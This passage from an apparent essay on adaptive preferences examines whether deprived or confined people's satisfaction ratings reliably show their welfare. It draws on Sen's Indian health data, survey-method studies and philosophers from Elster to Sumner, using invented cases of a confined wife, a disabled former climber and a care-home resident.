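Response consistency could easily fail for people with few options. The resident may expect little for herself at her age but still think that Beth deserves to go out alone. If her expectations fall only for herself, her own rating will rise while her rating of Beth stays the same, and researchers using the vignettes will wrongly conclude that her life has improved. If she expects less for everyone, the vignettes will correct for the change, but researchers won't be able to tell whether her expectations fell or she just started using higher numbers.

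Vignette equivalence is doubtful when the constraint affects how people imagine the situation. Someone who has lived on her own for sixty years may picture Beth waiting miserably for staff with a key, while a woman who has never gone out alone may picture a pleasant walk with company. They are rating two different lives, so the difference between their ratings of Beth is weak evidence of how they use the scale. More detail in the vignette would help, but no vignette can specify everything a reader might imagine.

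### Sen's evidence from India

Sen's best-known evidence that deprived people understate their problems comes from a health survey of the area around Singur, near Calcutta. The survey was carried out in 1944, a year after the worst of the Bengal famine, and Lal and Seal published the results in 1949 as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. In the figures usually quoted from Sen's account, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows.

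It's hard to believe that the widows were so much healthier. Widows were among the most deprived people in rural Bengal, and Sen gives other evidence that Indian women were disadvantaged. In *The Standard of Living*, he notes that women and girls died at higher rates than men and boys at most ages up to 35 and used medical services less. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's.

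Some of the widows may have reported so little illness because they thought constant tiredness was normal, and others because they felt they had no right to complain. Sen also discusses the claim that a typical rural Indian woman would not understand a question about her personal welfare, or would answer it by describing how her family was doing. He thinks she still has a welfare of her own, since undernourishment and disease are bad for her whether or not she thinks of them that way. He also thinks political change can alter how she sees her own interests.

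The comparison is still a weak basis for a general rule. Widowers could remarry more easily than widows, so the men who were still widowers may have been older and sicker. If male relatives were present during the interviews, the widows may have kept quiet about illnesses they knew they had. Sen himself mentions health surveys that found more illness among Indian women than men, so whatever kept the widows in Singur from reporting illness did not hide women's illness everywhere.

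In India, people in Kerala live much longer than people in Bihar or Uttar Pradesh but report far more illness. Better education and access to doctors could explain this, because people who see doctors learn what is wrong with them. Kerala's population is also older, which would raise the true rate of illness.

Critics cite more recent data in which poor Indians report more illness than rich ones, though one might expect the opposite if deprivation made people report less illness. But these data don't rule out under-reporting. Suppose that 40% of poor people and 20% of rich people are ill, and that the rich report every illness while the poor report only 70% of theirs. The poor would still report more illness than the rich (28% versus 20%), but the survey would show a gap of 8 percentage points instead of the true 20.

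In *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023) tested Sen's idea more directly. They asked 2,311 adults in five Indian states to value standard descriptions of ill health, such as having severe pain and moderate difficulty walking. Respondents chose between ten years in the described state and a shorter time in perfect health, and the interviewer varied the shorter time until the respondent had no preference. Someone who thinks six years in perfect health is as good as ten years in the described state gives that state a value of 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. Because people answer in years of life, they can't shift the meaning of the numbers as they can on a scale from 0 to 10.

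Jyani and colleagues do not list wealth, schooling or sex among the significant factors. They conclude that inequalities in self-reported illness cannot be due to "positional objectivity", Sen's term for the idea that what people observe depends on their position. Ill people also rated the same health states as worse than healthy people did, so illness did not seem to make them more tolerant of it.

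The result is useful, but the conclusion is too strong. People's valuations did vary with their religion, state and family type, which are all part of social position. The test also gave respondents a description of the illness. A widow who thinks her back pain is just part of getting old might value "moderate pain" as a rich man does, yet tell a survey that she has none. The analysis also left out 301 interviews because the respondents had not understood the task. If those respondents tended to be poorer or less educated, leaving them out could have made the groups look more alike.

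Comparing what people report with medical tests avoids some of these problems. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) did this for hypertension and lung disease and found that self-reports substantially understated both. For hypertension, the most likely explanation is that most people with high blood pressure feel nothing and many have never had it measured. They lack information, and measuring their blood pressure would correct their answers without changing what they expect from life.

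In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, Chen and Mahal (2010) compared older people's ratings of their overall health with more objective signs of disability and illness. They found that region generally had a significant effect on how women perceived their health. This supports a modest version of Sen's claim, that social surroundings influence how people describe the same condition.

Defenders of self-reports point out that people's ratings of their own health help predict who will die. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review that found such ratings improved predictions of mortality in most studies. So the ratings contain real information. But if every widow understated her illness by the same amount, the ratings could still predict deaths among widows, and separately among widowers, while a comparison between the two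 groups would be wrong.

Reported illness can also rise because people notice or disclose more of it. According to *Emerging trends and patterns of self-reported morbidity in India*, self-reported illness doubled between 1995 and 2014, and reported heart and circulatory disease rose almost sevenfold. Life expectancy in India also rose during this period. Some of the increase in reported illness must be real, since older populations have more chronic disease, but some is probably due to more frequent diagnosis.

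The Indian evidence shows that deprived people can be much sicker than they say, but not that they always under-report illness or that adaptation is the main reason when they do. Missing diagnoses may explain as much of the under-reporting as low expectations do, and are much easier to fix.

### When people do not say what they think

Vignettes and calibration questions correct for how a sincere person uses a scale, but they can make things worse when someone is hiding her opinion. Suppose the resident privately rates her life 3 but says 8 because she is afraid of the staff. She has no reason to lie about the women in the vignettes, so she gives Ann an 8, Beth a 5 and Carol a 2. Adjusting her answer using the vignettes would put her level with Ann, who goes out whenever she likes.

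People may answer insincerely out of fear, in which case their answers should depend on who asks. Clark, Scott, Boydell and Goering (1999) randomly assigned 120 users of mental health services to be interviewed by either a staff member or another service user. Overall satisfaction was similar, but people gave a greater number of extremely negative answers to fellow service users. Polowczyk and colleagues (1993) also found that psychiatric outpatients reported somewhat lower satisfaction when surveyed by other patients than by staff.

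These differences are too small to explain a rise from 3 to 8. But the people in these studies lived in the community and could go home after the interview. A resident who depends on the staff to wash her and open the door has more to lose from an honest answer, so the difference could be much larger in a locked care home. A home's average score can also hide the residents who matter most, since a few serious complaints would hardly change it.

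Gratitude can raise a rating even when the resident doesn't feel threatened. She may think of her life as a 6 but say 8 because the care assistants work hard and a 6 would feel like a criticism of them. Promising confidentiality would help less, because she isn't worried about being found out. It might be better to ask how kind the staff are and then, separately, how much she likes living there. She could also answer factual questions, such as how often she went outside last week, without seeming ungrateful.

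Some people agree with whatever an interviewer suggests, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Sigelman and colleagues (1981) asked people with intellectual disabilities pairs of opposite questions, such as whether they were usually happy and whether they were usually sad. Many said yes to both. An interviewer who asked only the first question would have recorded them all as happy. Questions that offer two alternatives avoid this problem, but some people then tend to choose whichever they heard last.

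Researchers can estimate how common fear is without asking anyone to admit to it. They could read three harmless statements, such as "I had a visitor this week", to half of a large group of residents and ask each person only how many are true. The other half would hear the same three statements plus "I am afraid to complain about the staff". If the first half counted 1.6 true statements on average and the second half 1.9, about 30% of residents would be afraid to complain. But this gives an estimate only for the group, so it can't show whether the resident who said 8 is one of the 30%.

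## Is contentment with limited options good for the person who has it?

Suppose all the earlier doubts about the resident's 8 are unfounded, so she isn't afraid of the staff, uses the numbers as she did last year, and feels as content as she says. But she still has very few options, and she might be content only because she no longer wants the ones she lacks. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of contentment is good for the person who has it.

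Two invented people, Nora and Tom, both rate their lives 8 and mean it. Nora is 45, and her husband does not let her leave the house without him. As a girl she wanted to be a nurse, but she lost interest after she married and now says that nursing is dirty, thankless work. Tom is also 45 and has been unable to walk since a car accident when he was 30. He used to go climbing every weekend, but he lost interest too and now says that climbing is for show-offs. Nora enjoys her children and her garden, and Tom enjoys his job and his friends. Neither has noticed that they lost interest in something at about the time it became impossible.

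Tom and Nora changed their minds in the same way, so anyone who objects to how Nora's preferences formed should also object to how Tom's did. Many people would nonetheless trust Tom's 8 more than Nora's.

### The fox who no longer wants the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Elster uses the fable of the fox and the grapes to criticize utilitarianism, which he takes to judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. Once the fox has decided that the grapes are sour, a utilitarian must conclude that he loses nothing by being kept from them, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he would never get them. Elster concludes that it is hard to justify the fox's exclusion by pointing to his preferences, since the exclusion produced them.

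The same circularity could arise in policy decisions. Suppose a council closes a bus route, residents along it gradually lose interest in going into town, and a survey a few years later finds no demand for a bus. The survey is accurate, but it would be odd for the council to use it to justify the closure, because the closure led to the lack of demand.

Elster denies that the fox's preferences can justify the distribution of grapes, but he does not say that the fox is unhappy or would be better off longing for them. By his argument, Nora's husband cannot defend keeping her at home by saying that she doesn't want to go out. The argument also applies to Tom if a climbing centre refuses to buy a harness for disabled climbers because none of them has ever asked for one.

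Elster also counts fewer preferences as adaptive than later writers do. Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development* that Elster excludes preference changes that come from learning, which are usually hard to reverse. Someone who tries both the city and the country and learns that she prefers the country will still prefer it after she moves back to the city, whereas someone with adaptive preferences likes whichever one she is living in. Elster also treats manipulation by someone else as a separate problem, so if Nora's husband had deliberately manipulated her into despising nursing, Elster would not call the result sour grapes.

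He doesn't make this complaint about people who deliberately adjust what they want, which he calls character planning. A runner with a bad knee, for example, might decide to take up swimming and train herself to enjoy it. People who do this tend to value their remaining options more, rather than disparaging what they can't have, as the fox does. The fox also tends to end up disliking grapes more than his peace of mind requires.

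According to one of Elster's tests, which Nussbaum quotes, if someone wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped the want. The resident who turned down a real offer of care at her daughter's house passes this test, so we can take her preference at face value, but Nora and Tom have had no such offer.

### Does it matter that the person cannot see the cause?

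Elster thinks that adaptive preferences are not autonomous, but he never fully defines autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three ways Elster separates the fox from the character planner, and argues that none works.

Elster calls the fox's change of mind "purely causal", but the runner's decision to take up swimming presumably has causes too. He also says that the change happens without the fox being aware of it, but so do most changes in what people want, and nobody thinks that getting hungry at lunchtime threatens a person's autonomy. Finally, he says that the planner's preferences follow from her higher-order preferences, or preferences about what to prefer. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she suppresses her reluctance because she has learned to want to be an obedient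 wife. She is following her higher-order preference, and she seems *less* autonomous for it.

Colburn proposes a different test, based on autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Covert influences undermine autonomy. An influence is covert if it could not explain a person's preference once she knew about it. In an example Colburn borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people come out wanting some and believing they want it because it is delicious. A person who learned about the frames might stop wanting ice cream or find her own reasons for wanting it, but the frames could no longer fully explain her preference.

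The fox likewise cannot believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because they are out of reach. The runner, by contrast, can say that she took up swimming because of her knee and still enjoy it.

This distinction is clearer than Elster's, and it counts equally against Nora and Tom. Neither could keep their low opinion of nursing or climbing if they saw where it came from, unless they found other reasons for it. They might easily find some. Tom might say that he now has a family and would not risk climbing even if he could walk. His preference would then be his own on Colburn's account.

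But Colburn's test concerns autonomy, and a preference that fails it can still be good for the person. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), the philosopher Donald Bruckner replies that Colburn's argument does not show that anything is wrong with preferences that form covertly. Colburn accepts that his view will not persuade people who think autonomy is unimportant. If losing interest in climbing without noticing spared Tom years of grief, it is not obvious that he would have been better off losing interest deliberately.

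### What a person can do and be

Nussbaum shares Sen's worry that people who have been poor or oppressed for most of their lives learn to want little. Both propose to judge how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they can actually do and be, such as eat enough, see a doctor or leave the house.

Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women she met outside Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Until a government programme began to raise their awareness, they apparently felt no anger about these conditions and did not see themselves as malnourished. By the time Nussbaum met them, they were washing more often, protecting their food from flies, and pressing the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Their discontent had "gone way up", but they were happy with the changes and would not have chosen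 to go back to their old lives.

If these women had rated their lives before and after the programme, their ratings might well have fallen even though their lives improved. But Nussbaum reports conversations rather than ratings, and she learned about the women's earlier attitudes only afterwards. When she asked what had changed most, they answered at once, "as if in chorus", that they were cleaner. That could be shared enthusiasm or an answer they had learned to give visitors.

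Nussbaum argues that habit, fear and low expectations distort what people want, so their satisfaction is an unreliable sign of how they are doing. She also argues that being unable to get enough food or clean water is bad for people whether or not they mind. This second argument does not depend on adaptation, and it would hold even if every rating perfectly recorded how satisfied people were.

Nussbaum also thinks Elster is too quick to condemn people who, like the fox with the grapes, stop wanting what they cannot get. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish, and are probably better off without it. Nussbaum herself gave up wanting to be the world's best opera singer, and most short people who dream of basketball stardom eventually settle for something else. She thinks these cases differ from accepting hunger or violence because people have a right to food and safety but not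 to opera stardom. If she is right, we need a view about which goods matter most before we can say which adaptations are bad.

On her view, Nora is badly off because she cannot go where she likes or take a job, and her rating of 8 does not change that. Tom's case depends on how we describe the capability that matters. He cannot walk, but with a wheelchair, an adapted car and enough ramps, he might be almost fully able to get to work, see friends and travel.

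### Making the best of a bad set of options

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) defends a preference-satisfaction theory of welfare. Baber thinks that critics confuse preferences with desires. For Baber, a desire is something a person feels, such as a craving, while a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another after proper deliberation and with all the relevant information. People can therefore have a preference without feeling anything, and can be wrong about what they prefer.

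On this account, the fox stopped yearning for the grapes but never stopped preferring them. He would still jump for them as soon as they came within reach. His exclusion therefore counts as a loss, and Elster's objection fails.

Baber applies the same idea to Jayamma, one of the women in Nussbaum's book. She carried bricks at a kiln, where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion, and her husband spent his own wages on himself. She didn't complain. Nussbaum thinks she had adapted and had no sense that this was wrong. Baber thinks Jayamma saw how things went for women like her, correctly concluded that she could not do better, and avoided upsetting herself about it.

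Nora might rank her possible situations in the same way as Baber thinks Jayamma does.

| Rank | Nora's situation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Free to go out, and not frustrated |
| 2 | Confined to the house, and not frustrated |
| 3 | Confined to the house, and frustrated |

Nora is better off content than she was when she longed to go out, and nobody should want to take that contentment from her without giving her something in return. But she would be better off still if she could go out, even though she no longer longs to. Baber compares this to dieting. A dieter who has trained herself not to crave cheese is better off than one who craves it all day, but she would be even better off if she could eat cheese without gaining weight.

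If this ranking is right, we don't need a list of capabilities to explain what is wrong with Nora's life, but it may not be right. Baber objects that Nussbaum never discussed with Jayamma what she thought her rights were, so Nussbaum's account of Jayamma's mind is speculative. That seems fair. Baber's own claim that Jayamma would eagerly take a better job is more plausible, but it is also a guess, since nobody in the dispute reports having offered her one.

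*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a harsher case of the kind Baber has in mind. A mother marries off her ten-year-old daughter because she cannot feed her and thinks the girl will survive only with a husband who has money. The mother knows that child marriage harms girls and doesn't think it is good. An outsider who recorded only her decision might conclude that she approved of the custom.

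More generally, it is hard to describe the "proper deliberation" that reveals a person's preferences. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly reflects on the facts, free from pressure by people with authority. He thought this would remove mistaken desires without relying on any values. Nussbaum doubts that it avoids relying on values. She points out that excluding authority and intimidation already shows a commitment to independence, and that Brandt treats it as a factual mistake for adults to care very much about their parents' attitudes. If we insist that Nora deliberate away from her husband, he could say we have assumed that wives should think for themselves.

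The husband would be partly right. Removing a threat seems like an ordinary way to find out what someone prefers, whatever one thinks about marriage. Removing Nora's religion or her respect for her mother as well is much harder to justify, though both might be keeping her at home. If she would still choose to stay in after proper deliberation, Baber's theory gives no reason to think going out would be better for her. Baber accepts that some people really have adapted in this way, but thinks they are less common than other writers suggest.

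### Preferences a person would stand by

Bruckner goes further and defends many preferences that really are adaptive. He considers such a preference rational if the person who has it "would endorse it upon reflection", as quoted in Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*. She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it.

Breakey supports this with the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now an adult, free of her parents, and loves the game. Although her love of tennis came from coercion, banning her from playing would plainly harm her. So a preference can matter to a person's welfare even if other people had no right to give it to her.

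Breakey also explains why it might be good to stop wanting what one can't have, which he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans. A person who keeps wanting it will be disappointed, will worry about things she doesn't control, may find the wanting itself painful, and will spend effort she could use on something else.

He distinguishes this from the fox's mistake. The fox could sensibly have stopped wanting the grapes, but he also came to believe, without evidence, that they were sour. Tom could have lost interest in climbing without deciding that climbers are show-offs. It also differs from resignation. A resigned person, in Breakey's sense, still wants things but has learned that nothing she does will help, or that her wishes don't count. She is not happy. If Nora is resigned in this sense, she is not content, and her 8 needs another explanation. If she is resigned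 only in the everyday sense of having accepted her situation, she may be as happy as Tom.

Nora, however, would probably pass Bruckner's test, because she would examine her preference for staying at home using values she learned in the same house, and conclude that a good wife belongs there. Friedman's example of the obedient wife raises the same problem, since her considered view of herself is what seems wrong. Bruckner accepts that some kinds of reflection shouldn't count and that requiring full information would be too demanding. But without a standard between these, the test will pass anyone whose upbringing taught them thoroughly enough to approve of their constraints.

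His conclusion may still be right, since he argues only that such preferences can be rational and worth pursuing, not that a person who satisfies them has a good life. If Nora likes her garden more because she can't leave it, she has good reason to plant roses.

### Is adaptation the problem at all?

According to Dale Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), philosophers have paid too much attention to adaptation. They often treat adaptive preferences as a reason to revise their theories of welfare, morality or justice. Dorsey grants that some of these preferences may be bad guides to what is good for people, but denies that adaptation is the reason.

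We can test this by imagining that Nora has a sister who grew up with every opportunity, was offered a place to train as a nurse, and turned it down to marry a man who would never let her out alone. The sister has always wanted this life, so she has not adapted to it. If we think the confinement is bad for her too, adaptation cannot be what makes it bad for Nora. If we think the sister is fine because she chose her life from a wide range of options, our objection to Nora's situation is that she never had that range. Either way, we can state the problem without mentioning adaptation.

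Sour grapes may have one distinctive fault. Luc Bovens, whose view Colburn summarizes, thinks the fox changes his opinion of particular things without reconsidering what makes things of that kind desirable. Suppose Nora calls nursing thankless work but is proud of her niece for becoming a nurse. Her general view of nursing has not changed, so her low opinion of it as a job for herself looks like a defence. If she had reconsidered the whole profession, we would have less reason to doubt her. But Tom could just as easily have this fault, and it concerns one opinion rather than whether Nora's life is going well.

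If Dorsey is right, learning that someone's contentment is adaptive should not by itself make us trust it less. We should instead look for a problem that would count against a preference however it arose, such as a false belief or damage to the person's health.

### Believing disabled people

Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and some say that they would not want a cure. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes worries that the idea of adaptive preferences makes it easy to dismiss this testimony by saying that they have just adapted. She asks how anyone who says this knows it. Usually they assume that disability makes people worse off and infer that anyone who is content with it must have lowered her expectations. But disabled people who say their lives are good dispute that assumption, so the argument is circular.

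People could dismiss almost anyone's contentment as adaptation to their circumstances. Someone who thinks being gay is a misfortune could explain away every happy gay man this way. Disabled people already find that others don't take their word about their own lives, and a theory that treats their satisfaction as a symptom of adaptation makes this worse.

Barnes does not deny that people sometimes adapt to things that are bad for them, but she asks for a reason to think they have done so that doesn't already assume it. Panel surveys of people who became disabled provide little reason of this kind. Ratings fell at the onset of disability and often recovered only partly, but losing an ability can be painful even if living without it is not bad in itself, and the falls also reflect pain, lost work and other people's behaviour. The surveys give us some reason to expect that disability lowered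 Tom's welfare for a while, but very little reason to overrule him fifteen years later.

Nora might use the same argument. She says her life is good, and outsiders who believe confinement is bad for women say she has adapted. Some writers have made this complaint against Western feminists on behalf of women in poorer countries. In Nora's case, though, there is more independent evidence that her situation is bad for her. Her husband could hurt her without anyone finding out, and she can't get to a doctor if he refuses to take her. Neither worry depends on assuming she has misjudged her happiness.

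### Khader's definition

Serene Khader's definition tries to keep the concern about Nora without insulting people like Tom. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and we do not think the person would have formed it in better conditions.

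According to a review of Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks oppressed people often make reasonable choices within the limits they face, and she does not want to question their autonomy. She considers their adaptive preferences a problem because they don't lead to flourishing lives, whereas Elster and Colburn are concerned with how a preference forms.

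Nora's preference for staying in meets the first condition if confinement damages her health, safety or relationships, and it probably meets the other two. If Tom has work, friends and decent health, his contentment fails the first condition, because what he wants doesn't harm him, even if an accident led him to want it. The other two conditions then don't matter.

Khader keeps the idea of flourishing basic and somewhat vague, because people from different cultures agree more about basic flourishing than about the details of a good life. But because the definition is vague, someone who thinks that being able to walk is part of basic flourishing could use it to dismiss Tom, so Barnes's argument has to come first.

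Khader also says that outsiders tend to mistake a person's lack of options for a psychological problem, miss that she is giving up one good to protect another, and fail to recognize unfamiliar forms of flourishing. The mother who marries off her daughter shows how easy the first two mistakes are to make. Evidence on how common real adaptation is remains mixed. LibreTexts cites David Clark's conclusion that studies in poor countries give only limited support to the idea of adaptation. It also cites Tania Burchardt's work on a British cohort born in 1970, which found that teenagers from disadvantaged backgrounds had lower aspirations and that past deprivation strongly influenced whether those who could stay in education did so.

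### Happiness that is informed and autonomous

L. W. Sumner bases welfare on happiness, by which he means being satisfied with one's life as well as feeling good. He accepts that deprived people can be happy for bad reasons, but doesn't want to judge their lives by a list of objective goods. He therefore counts happiness as welfare only when it is informed and autonomous.

Happiness is informed if it would survive the person learning the facts that matter to her. If a man is happily married only because he doesn't know that his wife despises him, his happiness isn't informed. Happiness is autonomous if the person judges her life by standards that are really her own, and not the result of indoctrination, manipulation or similar conditioning. Sumner thinks we should accept what people say about their own satisfaction unless there is evidence that one of these conditions fails.

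According to this theory, Tom is well off. He has lived both with and without the disability, so he knows more about the difference than most people, and nobody trained him to expect little. It is less clear that Nora is well off. If her parents and husband taught her that a decent woman has no business wanting to go out, they helped shape the standards by which she judges her life. She may also never have met a married woman who comes and goes as she likes, and she might stop being satisfied if she did.

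Unlike Elster and Colburn, Sumner can therefore distinguish between two people who changed their minds in the same way, because he considers who influenced them and how. But it is hard to say which influences are acceptable. Everyone gets their first standards from their parents without being asked, and Nora's parents may have believed what they taught her. Even if her happiness fails the test, we learn only that her rating of 8 is not good evidence of her welfare. The theory doesn't provide a replacement, and the right number might be 3 or 7.

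### What decides each verdict

None of these philosophers discusses Nora and Tom, so the table applies their views to the two cases as described.

| View | Nora | Tom | Premise behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Her lack of interest in going out can't justify keeping her in | His lack of interest in climbing can't justify a lack of facilities | A preference can't justify the limit that caused it |
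| Colburn | Less autonomous, unless she has other reasons | Less autonomous, unless he has other reasons | Influences that work only while hidden undermine autonomy |
| Sen and Nussbaum | Badly off, whatever she feels | Depends on what he can do with support | Some capabilities matter whether or not people want them |
| Baber | Better off free, if she would choose it | Better off cured, if he would choose it | What matters is what an informed person would choose |
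| Bruckner | Rational preference, if she would endorse it | Rational preference, if he would endorse it | A preference's origin doesn't matter if the person stands by it |
| Dorsey | Adaptation doesn't settle it | Adaptation doesn't settle it | Adaptation is not what makes a preference bad |
| Barnes | Doubt her only on independent evidence, which exists | Believe him | Doubting someone takes more than assuming her situation is bad |
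| Khader | Adaptive, if confinement harms her | Not adaptive, if he is flourishing | Basic flourishing decides which preferences are a problem |
| Sumner | Happy, but her 8 may not show her welfare | His 8 counts | Happiness must be informed and autonomous |

Elster, Colburn, Bruckner and Dorsey treat Tom and Nora alike, at least until we learn more about one of them. So anyone who trusts Tom but not Nora needs a further premise, either about what is good for people or about how other people have treated her.

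The second kind of premise can mislead us about welfare. Nora's husband is wronging her, and we could easily mistake anger at him for a judgment about how her life is going. Suppose instead that a rare allergy kept Nora at home, with the same garden, the same children and the same opinion of nursing. Anyone who would trust her rating of 8 in this case but not in the original was objecting to the husband rather than to her contentment. The cases still differ, since a husband might lose his temper or read her letters, but these differences concern her safety rather than her change of mind.

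The views also differ less about the contentment itself than the table might suggest. They differ about how much Nora is still missing, but none implies that she would be better off miserable in the same house. A hedonist would say that feeling content directly makes her life better, and Baber would say that it moves her up her own ranking. Nussbaum could agree that it is pleasant while denying that it makes up for the locked door.

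### The charge of paternalism

Any view that lets outsiders discount Nora's rating of 8 raises the question of what gives them the right. Nussbaum takes this question seriously, since critics accuse feminists who challenge women's satisfaction with their lives of brainwashing those women. She answers in part that traditions and threats can also shape what people want, so deferring to existing preferences is not neutral and tends to favour whoever had the power to shape them.

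Her other answer is that governments should aim to give people capabilities, not force people to use them. Nora should be able to go out, train as a nurse and keep her own money. If she has all this and still spends her days in the garden, that is up to her. Terlazzo defines autonomy in a similar way in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, where it depends on whether a person has good enough options, not on which of them she prefers. We can then say that Nora's circumstances leave her too little autonomy without denying that someone could autonomously want to be a housewife.

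What other people owe Nora does not depend on how she feels. We can therefore say that she should be free to leave without telling her that she is wrong about her own happiness, which removes much of the insult. Likewise, we could believe everything Tom says about his life and still think that the council owes him ramps.

It doesn't remove the whole problem, because someone may have to disturb Nora's contentment before she will use her new freedom or ask for it. Khader would have outsiders first discuss with her how the confinement affects her life, then look for a way forward with her. But even a respectful conversation could leave her angry about something she had stopped noticing.

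The anger may have been worth it if the door then opens, but otherwise Nora has dropped from second place in her ranking to third. Nussbaum says that we view it as progress when people realize they have a right to better treatment, even if they are not yet getting it. On Baber's account, Nora is worse off until she gets it. The women in Andhra Pradesh could protest together to a local government, whereas Nora would be alone in the house with her husband, and she would suffer if the people who talked to her had misjudged him.

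## When should a rating be read as welfare data?

The care home's kitchen tries out two lunch menus in alternate weeks. The resident rates her lunches 6 on average with the old menu and 8 with the new one. The kitchen can fairly conclude that the new menu is better for her, even if two years behind a locked door have taught her to expect very little. Under the formula rating = 5 + (state − standard), lunches that are really worth 4 and 6 get ratings of 6 and 8 if her standard is 3, and ratings of 4 and 6 if her standard is 5. The gap is 2 points either way, because a constant standard cancels out.

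Her 8 for life in the home is harder to use. To learn whether confinement is good for her, we need to compare life in the home with life somewhere else, but she is living only in the home. An old rating of her flat would not solve this, because the move may have changed her standard, and if it did, the standard would not cancel out when we compare the two ratings.

How much evidence a rating must provide therefore depends on how it will be used. The kitchen staff need her to answer honestly and to keep roughly the same standard for a few weeks. A council that cites her 8 as a reason to keep her behind the keypad needs much stronger evidence, and she suffers if the council is wrong. Five tests can help to tell whether a rating is strong enough evidence for that use.

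### Do people with low ratings leave when they can?

If satisfaction scores are informative, people who give a situation a low score should leave it sooner. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested this using annual surveys of the same people in Britain, Germany and Australia. They compared people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year with whether they had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the next.

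In all three countries, people with lower scores were more likely to leave. A given person was also more likely to leave after a year in which her score was unusually low for her. In most cases the relationship was close to a straight line, which suggests that people use the numbers fairly consistently.

A single satisfaction score also predicted leaving better than a set of facts about the person, including income, employment, education and family, in 9 of 12 comparisons. Most of the margins were small. For job changes in Germany, the model with the satisfaction score explained 10.3% of the variation, compared with 9.0% for the model with the other facts. For moving house in Australia, the facts did better, by 22.0% to 19.5%. Both kinds of model also included age and each person's usual tendency to leave, so the satisfaction score alone explains less than these percentages.

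Most of the people in these surveys could leave if they wanted to. Behind a keypad door, a happy resident and a miserable one have the same chance of walking out, so we can't test their ratings by seeing who leaves. Being unable to leave might itself stop the scale from working, so evidence that it works for people in general doesn't show that it works for these residents.

Even if low ratings clearly predicted who leaves, the *level* of the ratings would still be in doubt. If low expectations raised everyone's score by three points, the people with the lowest scores would still leave first. Some exits are also somebody else's decision. A partner can end a relationship, and Kaiser and Oswald acknowledge that a doctor or relative may arrange a hospital stay. They also say that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds in poorer countries, where leaving a bad job or home may be much harder.

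The test becomes useful when people get a chance to leave. Suppose a council offers funded places elsewhere to 40 residents of locked homes, half of whom had rated their lives 4 or below and half 7 or above. If 15 of the 20 with low ratings accept and only 4 of those with high ratings do, the ratings were a good indication of who wanted to leave. If 15 accept in each group, the high ratings were no indication of that. Low take-up is harder to interpret, since some people dislike where they live but fear moving more.

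### Does the judgment survive experience of the alternative?

Someone who has lived both with and without a constraint ought to judge it better than someone who has known only one of those conditions. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 colostomy patients by post, including 100 whose colostomies had been reversed to restore normal bowel function, and 567 members of the public online. Like Jyani and colleagues in India, they asked people how many years of life they would trade for good health.

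Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did. The former patients' valuations were similar to those of the public, most of whom had presumably never had one.

Former patients have lived both with and without a colostomy, but that isn't enough to show that their valuations are right and that current patients' higher valuations are a product of adaptation. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients may have forgotten what their days were like and relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them, which would explain why they agreed with people who had only imagined having one. Peeters and colleagues found a similar error in other colostomy patients.

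But the former patients may also have given low valuations because they really had a worse time. Their colostomies were all reversible, and in "Happily Hopeless" patients with reversible colostomies did not become more satisfied. Researchers could check by comparing what the former patients say now with ratings they gave while they still had the bag, but a single survey after the reversal doesn't include those earlier ratings.

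Perfect memories would not end the disagreement either, because a current patient has reasons to make peace with the bag that a former patient no longer has. The two could agree about every leak and ruined evening and still differ about how many years of life are worth giving up to avoid them.

Some parents of people with intellectual disabilities have also rated both a constrained situation and its alternative. From the 1970s onwards, many American institutions moved residents into ordinary housing, often against their parents' wishes. *Parent attitudes about residential placement before and after deinstitutionalisation*, a review of studies of these parents, reports that they were very satisfied with the institution before the move and even more satisfied with the community home afterwards. So a survey before the move would have measured the parents' satisfaction accurately but been a poor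 guide to what they would think once they had seen the alternative.

Rationalization could explain part of this, because parents approved of whichever arrangement was in place when they answered, but it doesn't obviously explain why they were *more* satisfied after the move. A comparison with families whose relatives moved from one institution to another would help separate the benefits of community living from the tendency to approve of whatever has just happened. The parents also still had some concerns about the new homes, and they were rating somebody else's life.

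### Later views of involuntary admission

When doctors admit someone to a psychiatric hospital against her will, they may hope she will thank them afterwards. Some call this the "thank you" test. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review by Katsakou and colleagues in which between 33% and 81% of patients later regarded their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial. The range is wide, and it covers two different judgments, since a patient could believe a drug helped her and still think nobody should have forced her to take it.

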